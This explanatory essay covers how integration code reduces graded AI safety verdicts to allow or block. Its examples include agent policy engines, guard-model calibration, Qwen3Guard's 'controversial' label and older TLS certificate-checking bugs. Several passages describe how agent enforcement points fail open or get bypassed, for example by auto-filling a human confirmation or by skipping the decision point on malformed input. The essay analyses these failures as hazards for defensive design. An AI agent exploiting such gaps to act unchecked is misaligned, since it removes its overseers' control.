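# How integration code reduces AI safety decisions to allow or block

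## What is a safety decision, and what is the code that carries it out?

In software, a safety decision is a judgment about whether to allow a request to an AI model, the model's reply, or an action the model is about to take for someone. The companies that sell AI models run these checks on their own servers. A customer can also write its own rules and run them in a *policy engine*, a program that evaluates rules against each case. Either way, the check tends to run in a different place from the product that relies on it, so a developer has to write code to connect the two.

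A *verdict* is what a check returns about a request, an output or an action. Some verdicts are just yes or no. A *graded verdict* has more than two possible values, or has a score, a reason or a condition attached. Its effect depends on the *integration code*, or glue code, that a developer uses to connect the service to the product. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025), a test of how well language models write such code, observes that getting it right is tedious and hard, especially because services keep changing. Integration code often handles only two outcomes, go ahead or stop. *Flattening* means reducing a graded verdict to allow or block, so that its other content has no effect.

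### The path of a verdict

The vocabulary comes from access control, the part of computer security that determines who may open which record. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing such rules, separates the *decision point*, which makes the decision, from the *enforcement point*, which carries it out. The decision point can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule covers the case, or Indeterminate if an error prevents the rules from yielding a result. A decision may also come with *obligations*, which the enforcement point must fulfill as a condition of allowing the action (redacting a field, for example), and with advice, which it may ignore.

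Builders of AI agents have adopted this scheme. An *agent* is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that acts through *tool calls*, in which it names a tool, such as "send e-mail", and supplies the arguments, such as the recipient and the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves the enforcement point from the data to the tool call, where it can stop an agent from sending a message even if the agent read the data lawfully. It also adds a third outcome, review by a person. A *confirmation request* is a verdict that holds an action until a person approves it. Recent designs use different names for this verdict, such as PROMPT in *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, and `require_confirmation` in Google's documentation for models that operate a computer screen.

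A verdict can pass through five stages between the rules and the person it affects. The decision point evaluates the case. The service interface puts the result into a fixed format, typically a web response with named fields. A *wrapper library*, software that hides one or several services behind a simpler or common interface, may then rename those fields, combine them or leave some out. The integration code reads whatever remains and acts on it. The last stage is the effect, such as whether a message is sent or a dialog box opens. Even the textbook design includes a translation step. In the data flow that OASIS describes, a component called the context handler converts the decision into the enforcement point's own format before it takes effect.

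Systems enforce decisions in different places. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a governance layer for agents in which a client library wrapped around each tool is the enforcement point. Every call goes to the decision point first. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for such layers, compares that arrangement with a network gateway. If all tool traffic runs through the gateway, agent-side code cannot bypass it. A library inside the application has access to far more information, including the user's original request and the conversation so far, but enforcement there depends on correct integration, and a bug or wrong setting can send a call straight to the tool.

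In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer or integrator who builds a service on it, and the end user. The integrator writes most of the integration code, but has usually written neither the model nor the check, and understands the check's verdicts mainly from their documentation.

### A customer file leaves by e-mail

Take a company whose AI agent handles account queries. The agent is about to e-mail a customer's file to an address outside the company. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* uses a close relative of this case, in which a user asks for a sales summary and the agent, having queried customer records, tries to e-mail an external partner; the sample rule there denies it outright. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lists the release of sensitive information outside an organisation among the actions that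 may need human approval. Suppose this company's policy is milder than the first and more detailed than the second. Its policy service returns:

```
decision:    allow
conditions:  redact account numbers
             user confirms
reason:      personal data
```

The integration code has one test:

```
if decision is not "deny":
    send
```

The verdict is "allow" rather than "deny", so the integration code sends the e-mail with the account numbers in it and without asking anyone to confirm. The policy was sound, the decision point applied it correctly, and the integration code received the complete verdict. Testing with one harmless message and one forbidden message will not reveal the fault, because the code handles both correctly.

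A more cautious developer might make the opposite error and send a message only when the verdict is "allow" with nothing attached. A message that the company wanted sent with a few digits removed would then not be sent at all. This loses legitimate use, whereas flattening the verdict to "allow" risks harm. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) includes both concerns in its definition of the problem, which is to get as much useful work as possible out of a company's agents while keeping the expected number of policy violations under a limit. A policy engine that blocks every task would meet the limit, but the agents would do no useful work.

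### Six ways of losing meaning

The one-line test goes wrong in several ways at once, and slightly different code would go wrong in others. The six kinds of loss below are grouped for convenience. They overlap, and the grouping does not come from any standard.

The most visible is that *several values merge into two*. The test puts "deny" on one side and everything else on the other. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (AARM) has five decisions: ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY (change the arguments first), STEP_UP (pause for approval) and DEFER (suspend until more is known). Under the company's test, every decision except DENY sends the e-mail. *Faramesh* (2026), another control layer for agents, has PERMIT, DEFER and DENY, and lets an action run only if the decision is PERMIT. This test is safer, but code that did nothing more would still treat DEFER as DENY. OASIS calls an enforcement point deny-biased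 if it permits access only on a Permit whose obligations it can meet, and permit-biased if it permits everything except a Deny. The company's code is permit-biased, though its developer probably never chose that.

Names add a trap of their own. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) a verdict is a pair, written

{allow, deny, modify, approve} × Ω,

where Ω stands for a set of obligations, possibly empty. The value "approve" there means that someone with authority still has to approve. A developer who skims the list could easily take it for a yes.

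*A value can change type* on the way. Some checks return a number, and code compares it with a *threshold*, the score above which it treats something as unsafe. In the scheme of Kaptein and colleagues, each rule j yields a probability π_j that the proposed action violates it, and the engine combines them into

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j),

the probability that the action breaks at least one rule (the formula treats the rules as independent). With two rules at 0.3 and 0.5, v is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. Thresholds then sort the score into pass, steer or block, where "steer" can mean pausing for human approval or giving the agent a hint about compliance. A developer who turns v into a true-or-false value with a single cut at 0.7 sends the message, and one who cuts at 0.6 blocks it. In both versions the middle outcome is gone. There is a further catch, which Kaptein and colleagues state openly: in the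 working system they describe, the scores so far express how serious a concern is and nobody has calibrated them as probabilities, so reading 0.65 as "65 per cent likely" would put in a meaning that was never there.

Converting text to a truth value is cruder. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the test `if decision:` passes for "deny" as well as "allow". A wrapper can also reduce structured data to plain text. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) fed agent frameworks an artificial tool result with "deny" in a structured field and "allow" in the accompanying text. With one framework's default settings, a program reading the model-facing output got "allow".

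Suppose the developer tightens the test to "if decision is exactly 'allow', send". This fixes the merging, but the account numbers still go out because *the code drops a condition*. The company's verdict has two conditions, and neither is in the field that the code reads. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a similar feature called argument rewrites, which are changes that the caller must make before the call goes ahead, such as removing an access key. The permission covers only the altered call.

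XACML's general account of obligations requires a conforming enforcement point to deny access unless it can interpret and carry out every obligation. The rule for permit-biased enforcement points appears less strict because it mentions obligations only in connection with Deny. In a draft of version 4.0, OASIS merges obligations and advice into a single element, the notice, and uses one attribute to mark which is which. Code that ignores this attribute cannot distinguish binding instructions from advice.

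*Dropping the reason* doesn't change whether the e-mail is sent, but without "personal data" the user can't tell from the verdict what to fix, and an auditor can't tell what kind of case it was. AI services attach reasons too, including when they decline to answer, which is called a *refusal*. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that on several Claude models a refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, with a category naming the policy area. The same page describes how to send the refused request to another model, which is called a *fallback*. Code that falls back after every refusal without checking the category discards the reason, as does a log that stores only "refused".

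Sometimes no verdict exists, and *the code reads a missing answer or an error as an answer*. If the policy service times out, the variable `decision` may be empty. The one-line test then sends the e-mail because empty is not "deny". To *fail open* is to let an action proceed when the safety check itself does not work, and to *fail closed* is to stop it. Both can be deliberate settings, and *No Decision Without a Record* describes a system in which a company picks one for each role that an agent can have. The one-line test fails open by accident. It would also permit an action on Indeterminate, the value XACML reserves for errors. Code that requires an exact "allow" fails closed, which is safer, but unless it records the outage separately, its log will show a refusal even though no one decided anything.

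This can happen even when the service is running. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw sent tool calls through four pieces of connecting code to the same decision point. The policy capped one argument, the number of search results, at 100. When the argument was 10³⁰, three of the four passed the call on and got a denial. The fourth, a hook for a coding agent, could not convert a number that large into the format it needed, so it never consulted the decision point. Depending on the configuration, the hook then either refused the call with no record of a decision or returned no verdict and only incremented a counter.

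Finally, *the code can answer a question meant for a person*. Suppose the company's policy requires the user to confirm. The developer notices this condition, but the agent runs overnight with nobody present, and the wrapper library will not proceed without a value in the field `confirmed`. The developer sets it to true. In one respect this is worse than ignoring the condition, because the record now shows a confirmation that no human gave. Some designs offer automatic approval as an option. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), a paused agent resumes after explicit approval, or after automatic approval if someone has configured it. Code can also record a missing reply as an answer. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* keeps "approved", "rejected" and "timeout" separate, and a timeout ends the action or leaves it on hold. If the code has only a yes-or-no field for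 the reply, it must record a timeout as either approval or rejection.

Code that avoids all this can be short. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives a 16-line algorithm for an enforcement point. It logs the decision, returns an error on DENY, and on REQUIRE_APPROVAL asks for approval and stops if the reply is no. It then applies any required changes to the arguments, runs the tool, redacts the output and logs the outcome. If the company's verdict were expressed in those terms, the user would be asked for approval and the recipient would get a file without account numbers. But the algorithm checks by name only for DENY and REQUIRE_APPROVAL, and any other decision continues to the tool. This works as long as the decision point returns only the values its designers planned for. If a later version added DEFER and nobody updated the enforcement point, a deferred e-mail would be sent immediately.

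## If an action either happens or does not, what does a yes-or-no answer lose?

A developer can reasonably argue for the one-line test. An e-mail either leaves the company or doesn't, and a more detailed verdict doesn't add a third outcome. Integration code must eventually reduce the verdict to allow or block, so it might as well do so immediately.

The e-mail will end up either sent or unsent, but the code does not have to decide which at once. It can first ask the user, who may know more than the policy service. It can also send the file with or without the account numbers. The code therefore has more than two actions to choose from, and we can use a small cost model to work out when an extra one is worth having.

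### Three actions and their costs

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that allowing a harmful request costs the company 100, in whatever unit it likes, and blocking a harmless one costs 5. Asking a person costs 1. The person catches 90% of the harmful requests and never turns down a harmless one. The expected costs are then

allow: 100p

block: 5(1 − p)

ask: 1 + 10p

where 10p is the harm that gets past the person. Allowing is cheapest as long as 100p is less than 1 + 10p, which means below p = 1/90, or about 0.011. Blocking is cheapest above p = 4/15, or about 0.27. In between, the company should ask. If it had nobody to ask, it would need only one threshold, at p = 1/21 (about 0.048), where allowing and blocking cost the same.

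Now take 10,000 requests in three groups. The table gives the total cost of treating everyone in a group the same way.

| Requests | p | Allow | Ask | Block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 | 0.001 | 900 | 9,090 | 44,955 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 4,050 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 8,000 | 900 | 100 |

The best policy allows the large group, asks about the middle one and blocks the small one, for a total of 2,800. If the integration code turns "ask" into "block", the total is 5,050, because 810 harmless requests in the middle group now fail. If it turns "ask" into "allow", the total is 10,000, and 99 harmful requests get through instead of 18. The company's test would do this, because it sends on anything except "deny".

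In this example, 5,050 is also the lowest expected loss that any yes-or-no check could achieve, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the middle group had p = 0.02 instead, the expected loss for those 900 requests would be 1,080 from asking, 1,800 from allowing and 4,410 from blocking. A check built to give only two answers would allow them. Cautious integration code that receives "ask" and blocks would incur the loss of 4,410, because the decision point's boundaries were set on the assumption that somebody would be asked. Reducing a graded verdict to allow or block can therefore lead to a greater loss than using a yes-or-no check from the start.

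The value of asking depends on the share r of the harm that the person catches. For a request in the original middle group, asking has a loss of 1 + 10(1 − r) and blocking has a loss of 4.5, so blocking has the lower loss when r is below 0.65. When r is below 0.21, asking is not the action with the lowest loss at any value of p. A user who approves every request out of habit has an r of zero.

### The reject option

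Pattern recognition researchers have studied this choice for more than half a century as the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to classify. Chow derived the best rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it with a penalty of 1 for an error and a fixed penalty c, between 0 and 0.5, for declining. The classifier should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − c. With two classes, it hands over every case where p lies between c and 1 − c. If c were above 0.5, guessing would always carry a lower expected penalty than declining. The example above differs in two ways: its errors have unequal penalties, which makes the band lopsided, and its reviewer is fallible, which raises the expected penalty for asking as p rises.

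*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi et al., 2026) applied the idea to content moderation. A language model judged each item, and a second, much simpler model used the first one's output to predict whether the judgment was right. If the judgment seemed unlikely to be right, the item went to a human reviewer. On a set of English texts judged by gpt-4o-mini, accepting every judgment cost $127. Sending an item to a reviewer whenever gpt-4o-mini's top probability was low cost $138 and required 339 reviews. Using the second model's predictions instead cost $38 and required 148 reviews.

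The $38 figure understates the method's cost, though. The cost formula adds a charge for each error that slips through and subtracts the same amount for each error that a reviewer catches, so it counts every avoided loss twice. Recalculating from the published totals with each avoided loss counted once gives roughly $120 for the second model's advice and $225 for the judge's raw confidence. Asking for a review based on a bad signal still looks like a mistake, but asking based on a good one now barely saves money. This is roughly what Chow's rule predicts, since a review in this study costs 0.64 times as much as an error.

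### When one bit is enough

A yes-or-no answer loses nothing relevant to the decision if all callers choose between the same two actions and agree on how bad each error is. If A is how bad it is to allow something harmful and B is how bad it is to block something harmless, they all want to block when the probability of harm, p, exceeds B/(A + B). The service can apply that threshold for them, and knowing p would not change any caller's choice.

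Both conditions are needed. A company with a reviewer on duty can use a middle answer that is useless to an agent running overnight with no one to ask. And if harm means a loss of 100 for one caller and 20 for another, and B is 5 for both, their thresholds for blocking are 0.048 and 0.2. At p = 0.10, the first should block and the second should allow, so any single flag is wrong for one of them.

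In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo was still the best choice where no more than 5% of the traffic is harmful and a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, but not where a miss is worse.

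A service that cannot know its callers' costs could publish a probability and let each of them apply a threshold. *Omniprediction* is the name for training one predictor to serve many decisions with different costs, as *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains. There is also a guarantee, for forecasts that are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the requests given a probability of 0.10, about one in ten turns out to be harmful. *U-Calibration* (2023) considers a forecaster whose users have unknown costs. If the forecasts are well calibrated, every user's average shortfall against a good fixed policy shrinks towards zero over time. Tuning the forecasts to a single measure of accuracy gives no such guarantee. (Calibration is sufficient here but not strictly necessary.)

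### A score is no cure by itself

Returning a score could fix this, but the thresholds 1/90 and 4/15 only make sense if the score equals p.

Often it isn't. A *guard model* is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It writes out a label, and a developer with access to the model's internals can turn this into a score by comparing the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, checked such scores for nine guard models on 12 public datasets. They sorted the predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct:

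ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The lowest average error among the guard models was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' responses. Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On prompts written to slip past safety measures, WildGuard still classified very well but had a calibration error of 34.9%, so a model's accurate labels don't show that its confidence scores are reliable.

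Hu's results, two years later, are similar. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Four dedicated guard models did better, with an average error of 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models, on benchmarks that didn't overlap with the guard models' training data. However, two of the four missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items. Most of the models tested are fairly small and open, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently. But a caller may be unable to check, since gpt-5.4-mini, which Hu ran for comparison, does not expose token probabilities.

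Overconfidence is especially damaging to a three-way rule because it pushes scores out of the middle range. The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, fitted on labelled data. Hu's fitted constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Suppose the company's scores were overconfident by the smallest of these factors and had no other error. A request with a true p of 0.10 has log-odds of about −2.2. Multiplying by 2.7 gives −5.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.003. This is below 1/90, so the integration code allows the whole middle group and the total is 10,000 again, even though the code has kept all three actions and applied the right thresholds.

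Fitting the constant takes little effort and cut calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6, but it has to be fitted on the traffic where it will be used. Half of Hu's test items are harmful, compared with fewer than 2% in the worked example. If the harmful and harmless items are otherwise alike in both places, a score of 0.50 that is perfectly calibrated on the test set corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.018 in the company's traffic. The company should ask about a request with that score, but a threshold carried over from the test set would block it.

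Calibration is also a poor guide to whether a score can pick out the cases that need a person, because rescaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged. When Hu sent the lowest-confidence half of the items to a reviewer, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo it was still 24.7%, although OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors in the test.

Confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated but still rank decisions usefully. Commercial guardrails often return only a discrete decision, so Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained separate models to estimate whether such a decision was correct. On datasets not used in training, none of the estimates was well calibrated, with average gaps of 20 points or more. Even so, one estimator could select about 36% of a guard model's decisions with an error rate of 10%, compared with about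 a third for the guard model on its own. Faulkner and colleagues advise choosing thresholds from observed error rates and not reading the scores as probabilities. Earlier work had found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors; *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Borrowed thresholds

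All this requires labelled examples from the developer's own traffic. A developer without them will be tempted to copy a threshold from someone else's documentation or assume 0.5.

OpenAI's free moderation service returns an overall flag, a flag for each category of harm and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The guide recommends the flag for a first pass and the scores for routing and review, and warns against using the scores as "an automatic blocking decision". The launch post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, describes the scores as calibrated probabilities. But OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) does not give the score at which content is flagged. It reports performance ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, on a measure where 1 is perfect, so a single threshold would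 behave very differently across categories. Developers have to rely on observations like that of one user in OpenAI's developer forum, who states in the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* that the flag thresholds are not at 0.50.

Even a score of zero can mean that the service did not check the input. Some categories, including hate, work only on text, so the service returns 0 for them when it receives an image alone. Code would naturally treat that 0 as "no risk", but it can detect these cases by checking another field, which lists the types of input each score applies to.

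Scores can also change, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. It warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. An application that requests `omni-moderation-latest` would get the new model without a code change and would still apply its old thresholds. Upgrades seem to have been rare so far, since the model that OpenAI documented in June 2026 dates from September 2024.

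A model's confidence that content is harmful is also different from the severity of the harm, so moving a confidence threshold does not by itself make a policy stricter or looser. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators grade 4,000 items on five levels of severity, then tested moderation models under a strict, a moderate and a loose policy. They tuned each open model's threshold separately for each policy, but the guard model Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that get flagged.) Their own model gives a severity score from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the strict, moderate and loose policies, or a threshold fitted to a small labelled sample. Severity is also hard to grade. A language model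 proposed the grades first, and human annotators agreed with it on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses.

### What happens to "controversial"

Qwen3Guard is unusual in having a third label, "controversial", in addition to "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, defines "unsafe" content as harmful in most settings and "safe" content as harmless in most. "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context, or that different applications would classify differently. To find examples, the team trained one version of the model that leaned towards "unsafe" and one that leaned towards "safe", and labelled items "controversial" when the two versions disagreed.

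So "controversial" is not a confirmation request, and it doesn't quite mean a middling p either. It marks the cases where callers with different policies should act differently. In its announcement, Qwen leaves it to each application to reclassify them as safe or unsafe. This is flattening by design, and the report measures what it does. These are F1 scores for the largest version of the model:

| Test set | "Controversial" counted as unsafe | "Controversial" counted as safe |
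| --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis (English prompts) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest (English prompts) | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (English prompts) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat (English prompts) | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| SafeRLHF (English responses) | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| RTP-LX (Arabic prompts) | 88.4 | 43.5 |

Within each row, the model and its verdicts are the same, and only the treatment of one label differs. In an application, that difference could be a single comparison in the integration code. The better choice depends on the test set's labelling policy, which is strict for Aegis and permissive for OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. On the Arabic prompts, the wrong choice halves the score.

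Qwen also trained a mid-sized version without the third label, so a flattened verdict can be compared with one that was binary from the start. On Aegis, the binary model scored 86.1, while the three-label model scored 90.9 with "controversial" counted as unsafe and 75.3 with it counted as safe. On ToxicChat, the binary model scored 71.1, while the three-label model scored 66.2 with "controversial" counted as unsafe and 80.9 with it counted as safe. Compared with using the binary model, a caller who flattens the third label the right way for the dataset gains about five to ten points, and one who flattens it the wrong way loses about five on ToxicChat and eleven on Aegis.

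The headline figures depend on callers choosing the better treatment. For English prompts, the largest model's reported average of 90.0 uses whichever treatment scored higher on each test set. An application that used the same treatment throughout would average about 86 with either one, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard model that returns only two labels.

A wrapper library's defaults can determine how controversial content is treated before the developer has thought about it. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3 Guard* describes a wrapper that converts the three labels into a true-or-false field called `valid`. "Controversial" becomes false unless the developer sets `strict=False`. The wrapper also supplies a score of 0.0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 1.0 for unsafe, and keeps the original label in a separate field that code can still read. The scores only record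 the order of the labels, so code that treats them as probabilities and blocks anything above 4/15 would wrongly block every controversial item.

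## What did certificate checking show about developers and security results?

Qwen3Guard's third label is recent, but developers were reducing security checks with several outcomes to a yes or no long before guard models existed. Since at least 2012, for example, researchers have documented misuse of the certificate check that programs run when they open an encrypted connection.

A program that connects to a bank's server normally uses TLS (Transport Layer Security, the successor to SSL), which encrypts the traffic. Encryption is no help if the program has connected to an impostor, so the server first presents a certificate, a signed document that ties a name such as bank.com to a cryptographic key. The program then has to check two things. The *chain of trust* must run from the certificate, through the authority that signed it and any authorities above that one, to a root authority that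 the program already trusts. The *host name* in the certificate must match the server that the program meant to reach. Neither check is enough alone, because anyone can write a certificate for bank.com and sign it themselves, and anyone who owns a domain can get a genuine certificate for that domain. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a Wi-Fi access point, can exploit a missing check to sit between the program and the real server and read everything. (A full check also covers expiry and revocation, and a revocation look-up can time out.)

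### Three attack certificates

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested how well software other than web browsers checks certificates. They diverted each program's connections to their own server, which presented a self-signed certificate with the right name, a self-signed certificate with a wrong name, and a genuine certificate for a different domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. A correct program would reject all three. To find out why a program connected anyway, the researchers read its source code or, if the source was closed, decompiled and traced the program.

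The programs that failed included the Java library for Amazon's EC2 cloud service, the code that Amazon and PayPal gave online shops for sending payment details, four shopping-cart programs, the instant messengers Trillian and AIM, and the Android app of Chase, a major US bank. An attacker could have collected card numbers and bank log-ins. The TLS libraries these programs used were mostly correct. Usually the fault was in the code that called them, because its developers had misunderstood an option, a parameter or a return value, or had switched the check off. Georgiev and colleagues don't report how many programs passed, so their study is evidence of how these errors happen, even at large companies, but not of how common they were.

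### "True" where the code needed 2

PayPal's and Amazon's PHP libraries connected using cURL, a popular tool and library (libcurl) for transferring data. It has one option for each check. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` turns the chain-of-trust check on or off. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` took three values in 2012, though it looks like another on/off switch. A value of 0 meant no check, 1 checked only that the certificate contained some name, and 2, the default, checked that the name was the right one.

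An early version of PayPal's library had both checks switched off. PayPal set out to fix this in the version of 27 April 2012. Without the surrounding syntax, the change was:

```
before:   VERIFYPEER = false
          VERIFYHOST = false

after:    VERIFYPEER = true
          VERIFYHOST = true
```

The new first line does what it appears to do. In the second, PHP converts "true" to the number 1, and the library stops comparing names. If PayPal had deleted that line, the default of 2 would have applied and the connection would have been safe. Amazon's library had the same two lines. In the bug report *Curl silently accepts boolean true for SSL_VERIFYHOST*, the PHP developer ircmaxell (2012) warned that such faults are very hard to find by reading code, because the code appears to verify the host.

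PayPal's change made the library reject self-signed certificates, but it would still accept a genuine certificate for another domain. A developer who tested the fix with a self-signed certificate, the easiest kind to make, would have seen the connection fail and concluded that the check worked.

This is the change of type described earlier, in which a value with three meanings passes through a type that allows only two. Here the meaning was lost before the check ran, because VERIFYHOST is a setting rather than a verdict.

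### Failures that looked like success

Lynx is a text-only web browser that other programs often call. It relied on a TLS library named GnuTLS, whose checking function reports its result in two places, a return value and a separate status field. For some errors, such as a missing certificate, the return value is negative. For others, including an untrusted signer, the function returns 0 and records the problem only in the status field. In outline, Lynx's code was:

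```
result = check_certificate(status)
if result < 0:
    if status includes "signer not found":
        message = "no issuer was found"
    ...
```

When the signer is untrusted, `result` is 0, so the program skips the whole block, including the inner test for that very error. The real code tests for this error twice, and neither test can run when the error occurs. Lynx did check host names correctly, so its weakness was the reverse of PayPal's, and it would accept a self-signed certificate with the right name.

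Trillian had a similar problem with OpenSSL, another widely used library. Unless a program sets a particular flag, OpenSSL's connection function returns 1 even if the chain of trust is invalid, and the program has to call a second function to find out whether the chain is valid. Trillian neither set the flag nor called the function. It didn't check host names either, so it accepted any certificate.

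Java's standard TLS library, JSSE, produced the third kind of false success. It uses a text field, `algorithm`, to decide which rules to apply when it compares names:

```
if algorithm is not empty:
    if algorithm is "HTTPS":
        compare names by the web's rules
    else if algorithm is "LDAP":
        compare names by LDAP's rules
    else:
        raise an error
```

LDAP is a protocol for looking people up in directories. A value that JSSE doesn't recognise raises an error. If the field is empty, the function skips the block and ends normally, just as it does when the names match. Java's higher-level interfaces for web connections filled in the field, but a lower-level one, `SSLSocketFactory`, left it empty. The warning that programs using `SSLSocketFactory` must compare names themselves was deep in a reference guide.

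Georgiev and colleagues guess that Java's designers wanted to let other protocols supply their own name check. This design has some justification. In the comments under Edge's report *Holes discovered in SSL certificate validation* (2012), a maintainer of a Perl TLS library noted that web, directory and mail protocols have different rules about wildcards in names, so a general library can't know which to apply. The maintainer had still come to accept that a library should make the check easy, and callers of the Perl library now only have to name the protocol and perhaps supply the host name.

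### One omission, inherited several times

In 2012 the most widely used version of Apache HttpClient, a Java library for web requests, was 3.1, from 2007. It used `SSLSocketFactory` without adding a name check. XFire, a package for calling remote services, used HttpClient 3.1, Amazon's EC2 library used XFire, and cloud clients used Amazon's library. The developer of such a client was four layers above JSSE's empty field, and could have written code with no mistakes that still accepted a genuine certificate for the wrong domain. Several of PayPal's Java libraries also lacked the check because they used a different package, Apache Axis, that omitted it.

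HttpClient's developers added a name check in version 4.0, but this version was a major redesign, and packages such as XFire went on shipping 3.1 for years. The new check also rejected some valid wildcard certificates. Rejecting a valid certificate is safer than accepting an invalid one, but it gives developers a reason to turn checking off. According to Georgiev and colleagues, this seemed to be developers' preferred response to any trouble with a TLS library.

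### An error that counted as a valid signature

In the cURL and JSSE cases the trouble began with an option or an input. A case from OpenSSL is closer to the flattening of a verdict. Its function `EVP_VerifyFinal` checks a digital signature and returns 1 if the signature is valid, 0 if it is invalid and −1 if an error prevented the check. Several callers tested the result like this:

```
if (!result)
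    reject
```

In C, every number except 0 counts as true, so the test rejects only 0 and treats −1 as a valid signature. An attacker could get past the check by sending a malformed signature that caused an error. OpenSSL's advisory *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009) describes the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2008-5077. The patch replaces about a dozen such tests with versions that treat −1 as a failure, for example by changing `!result` to `result <= 0`. The flaw affected programs connecting to servers whose certificates used DSA or ECDSA keys, but not RSA keys.

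These callers were inside OpenSSL itself. The documentation listed all three return values, but developers working on the same code base as the function still treated them as two. oCERT's notice *multiple OpenSSL signature verification API misuse* lists the same mistake in nine more packages' use of this function or a related one. They include the standard software for synchronising computers' clocks, the name server BIND and the software for Belgium's electronic identity card. Inexperience does not convincingly explain all of these mistakes.

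### cURL's reply

Georgiev and colleagues blamed the interfaces, and called cURL's "almost perversely bad". In a mailing-list post under the paper's own title, Daniel Stenberg (2012), who leads the cURL project, complained that the researchers had published this without sending a patch, a suggestion or a bug report. The next day, in *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012), he added that the interface had worked this way for over ten years without a single objection, and that PHP could perhaps refuse a true-or-false value for the option. He then changed the option anyway, twice. curl's documentation gives the history:

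| libcurl version | Effect of setting VERIFYHOST to 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 7.28.0 and earlier | Connects even if the name is wrong |
| 7.28.1 (November 2012) to 7.65.3 | Returns an error and keeps the previous setting, normally 2 |
| 7.66.0 (2019) and later | Same as 2 |

In *Using APIs without reading docs* (2014), Stenberg explains that libcurl returned an error at first, rather than treating 1 as 2 straight away, because many computers still had old copies of libcurl. If new copies had quietly accepted 1, developers would have kept writing it, and their programs would have been unsafe wherever they ran with an old copy. An error would make developers notice the mistake.

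Rejecting the value 1 worked less well in PHP. In blueness's *CURL >= 7.28.1 no longer support value 1 for CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST* (2012), a user reported in December that web pages were missing characters from the beginning. A PHP function that sets a list of options stopped at the first failure, and the user's program listed VERIFYHOST before the option that includes the page's headers in the output. VERIFYHOST failed, so PHP never set the header option, and the program treated the start of the page as headers and removed it. The function returned "false", but the program didn't check for that. PHP's developers responded by converting "true" to 2 and showing a notice. With an older libcurl, PHP showed a notice but still passed on the unsafe 1.

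Stenberg also disagreed that certificate checking is naturally a yes-or-no matter, since many users had asked him for finer control than the options gave. Even so, the 2019 change left VERIFYHOST with only two effects, and PayPal's two lines are now correct without being edited. Losing the middle value did no harm because it had almost no legitimate use, and Stenberg later called it a silly mode to offer.

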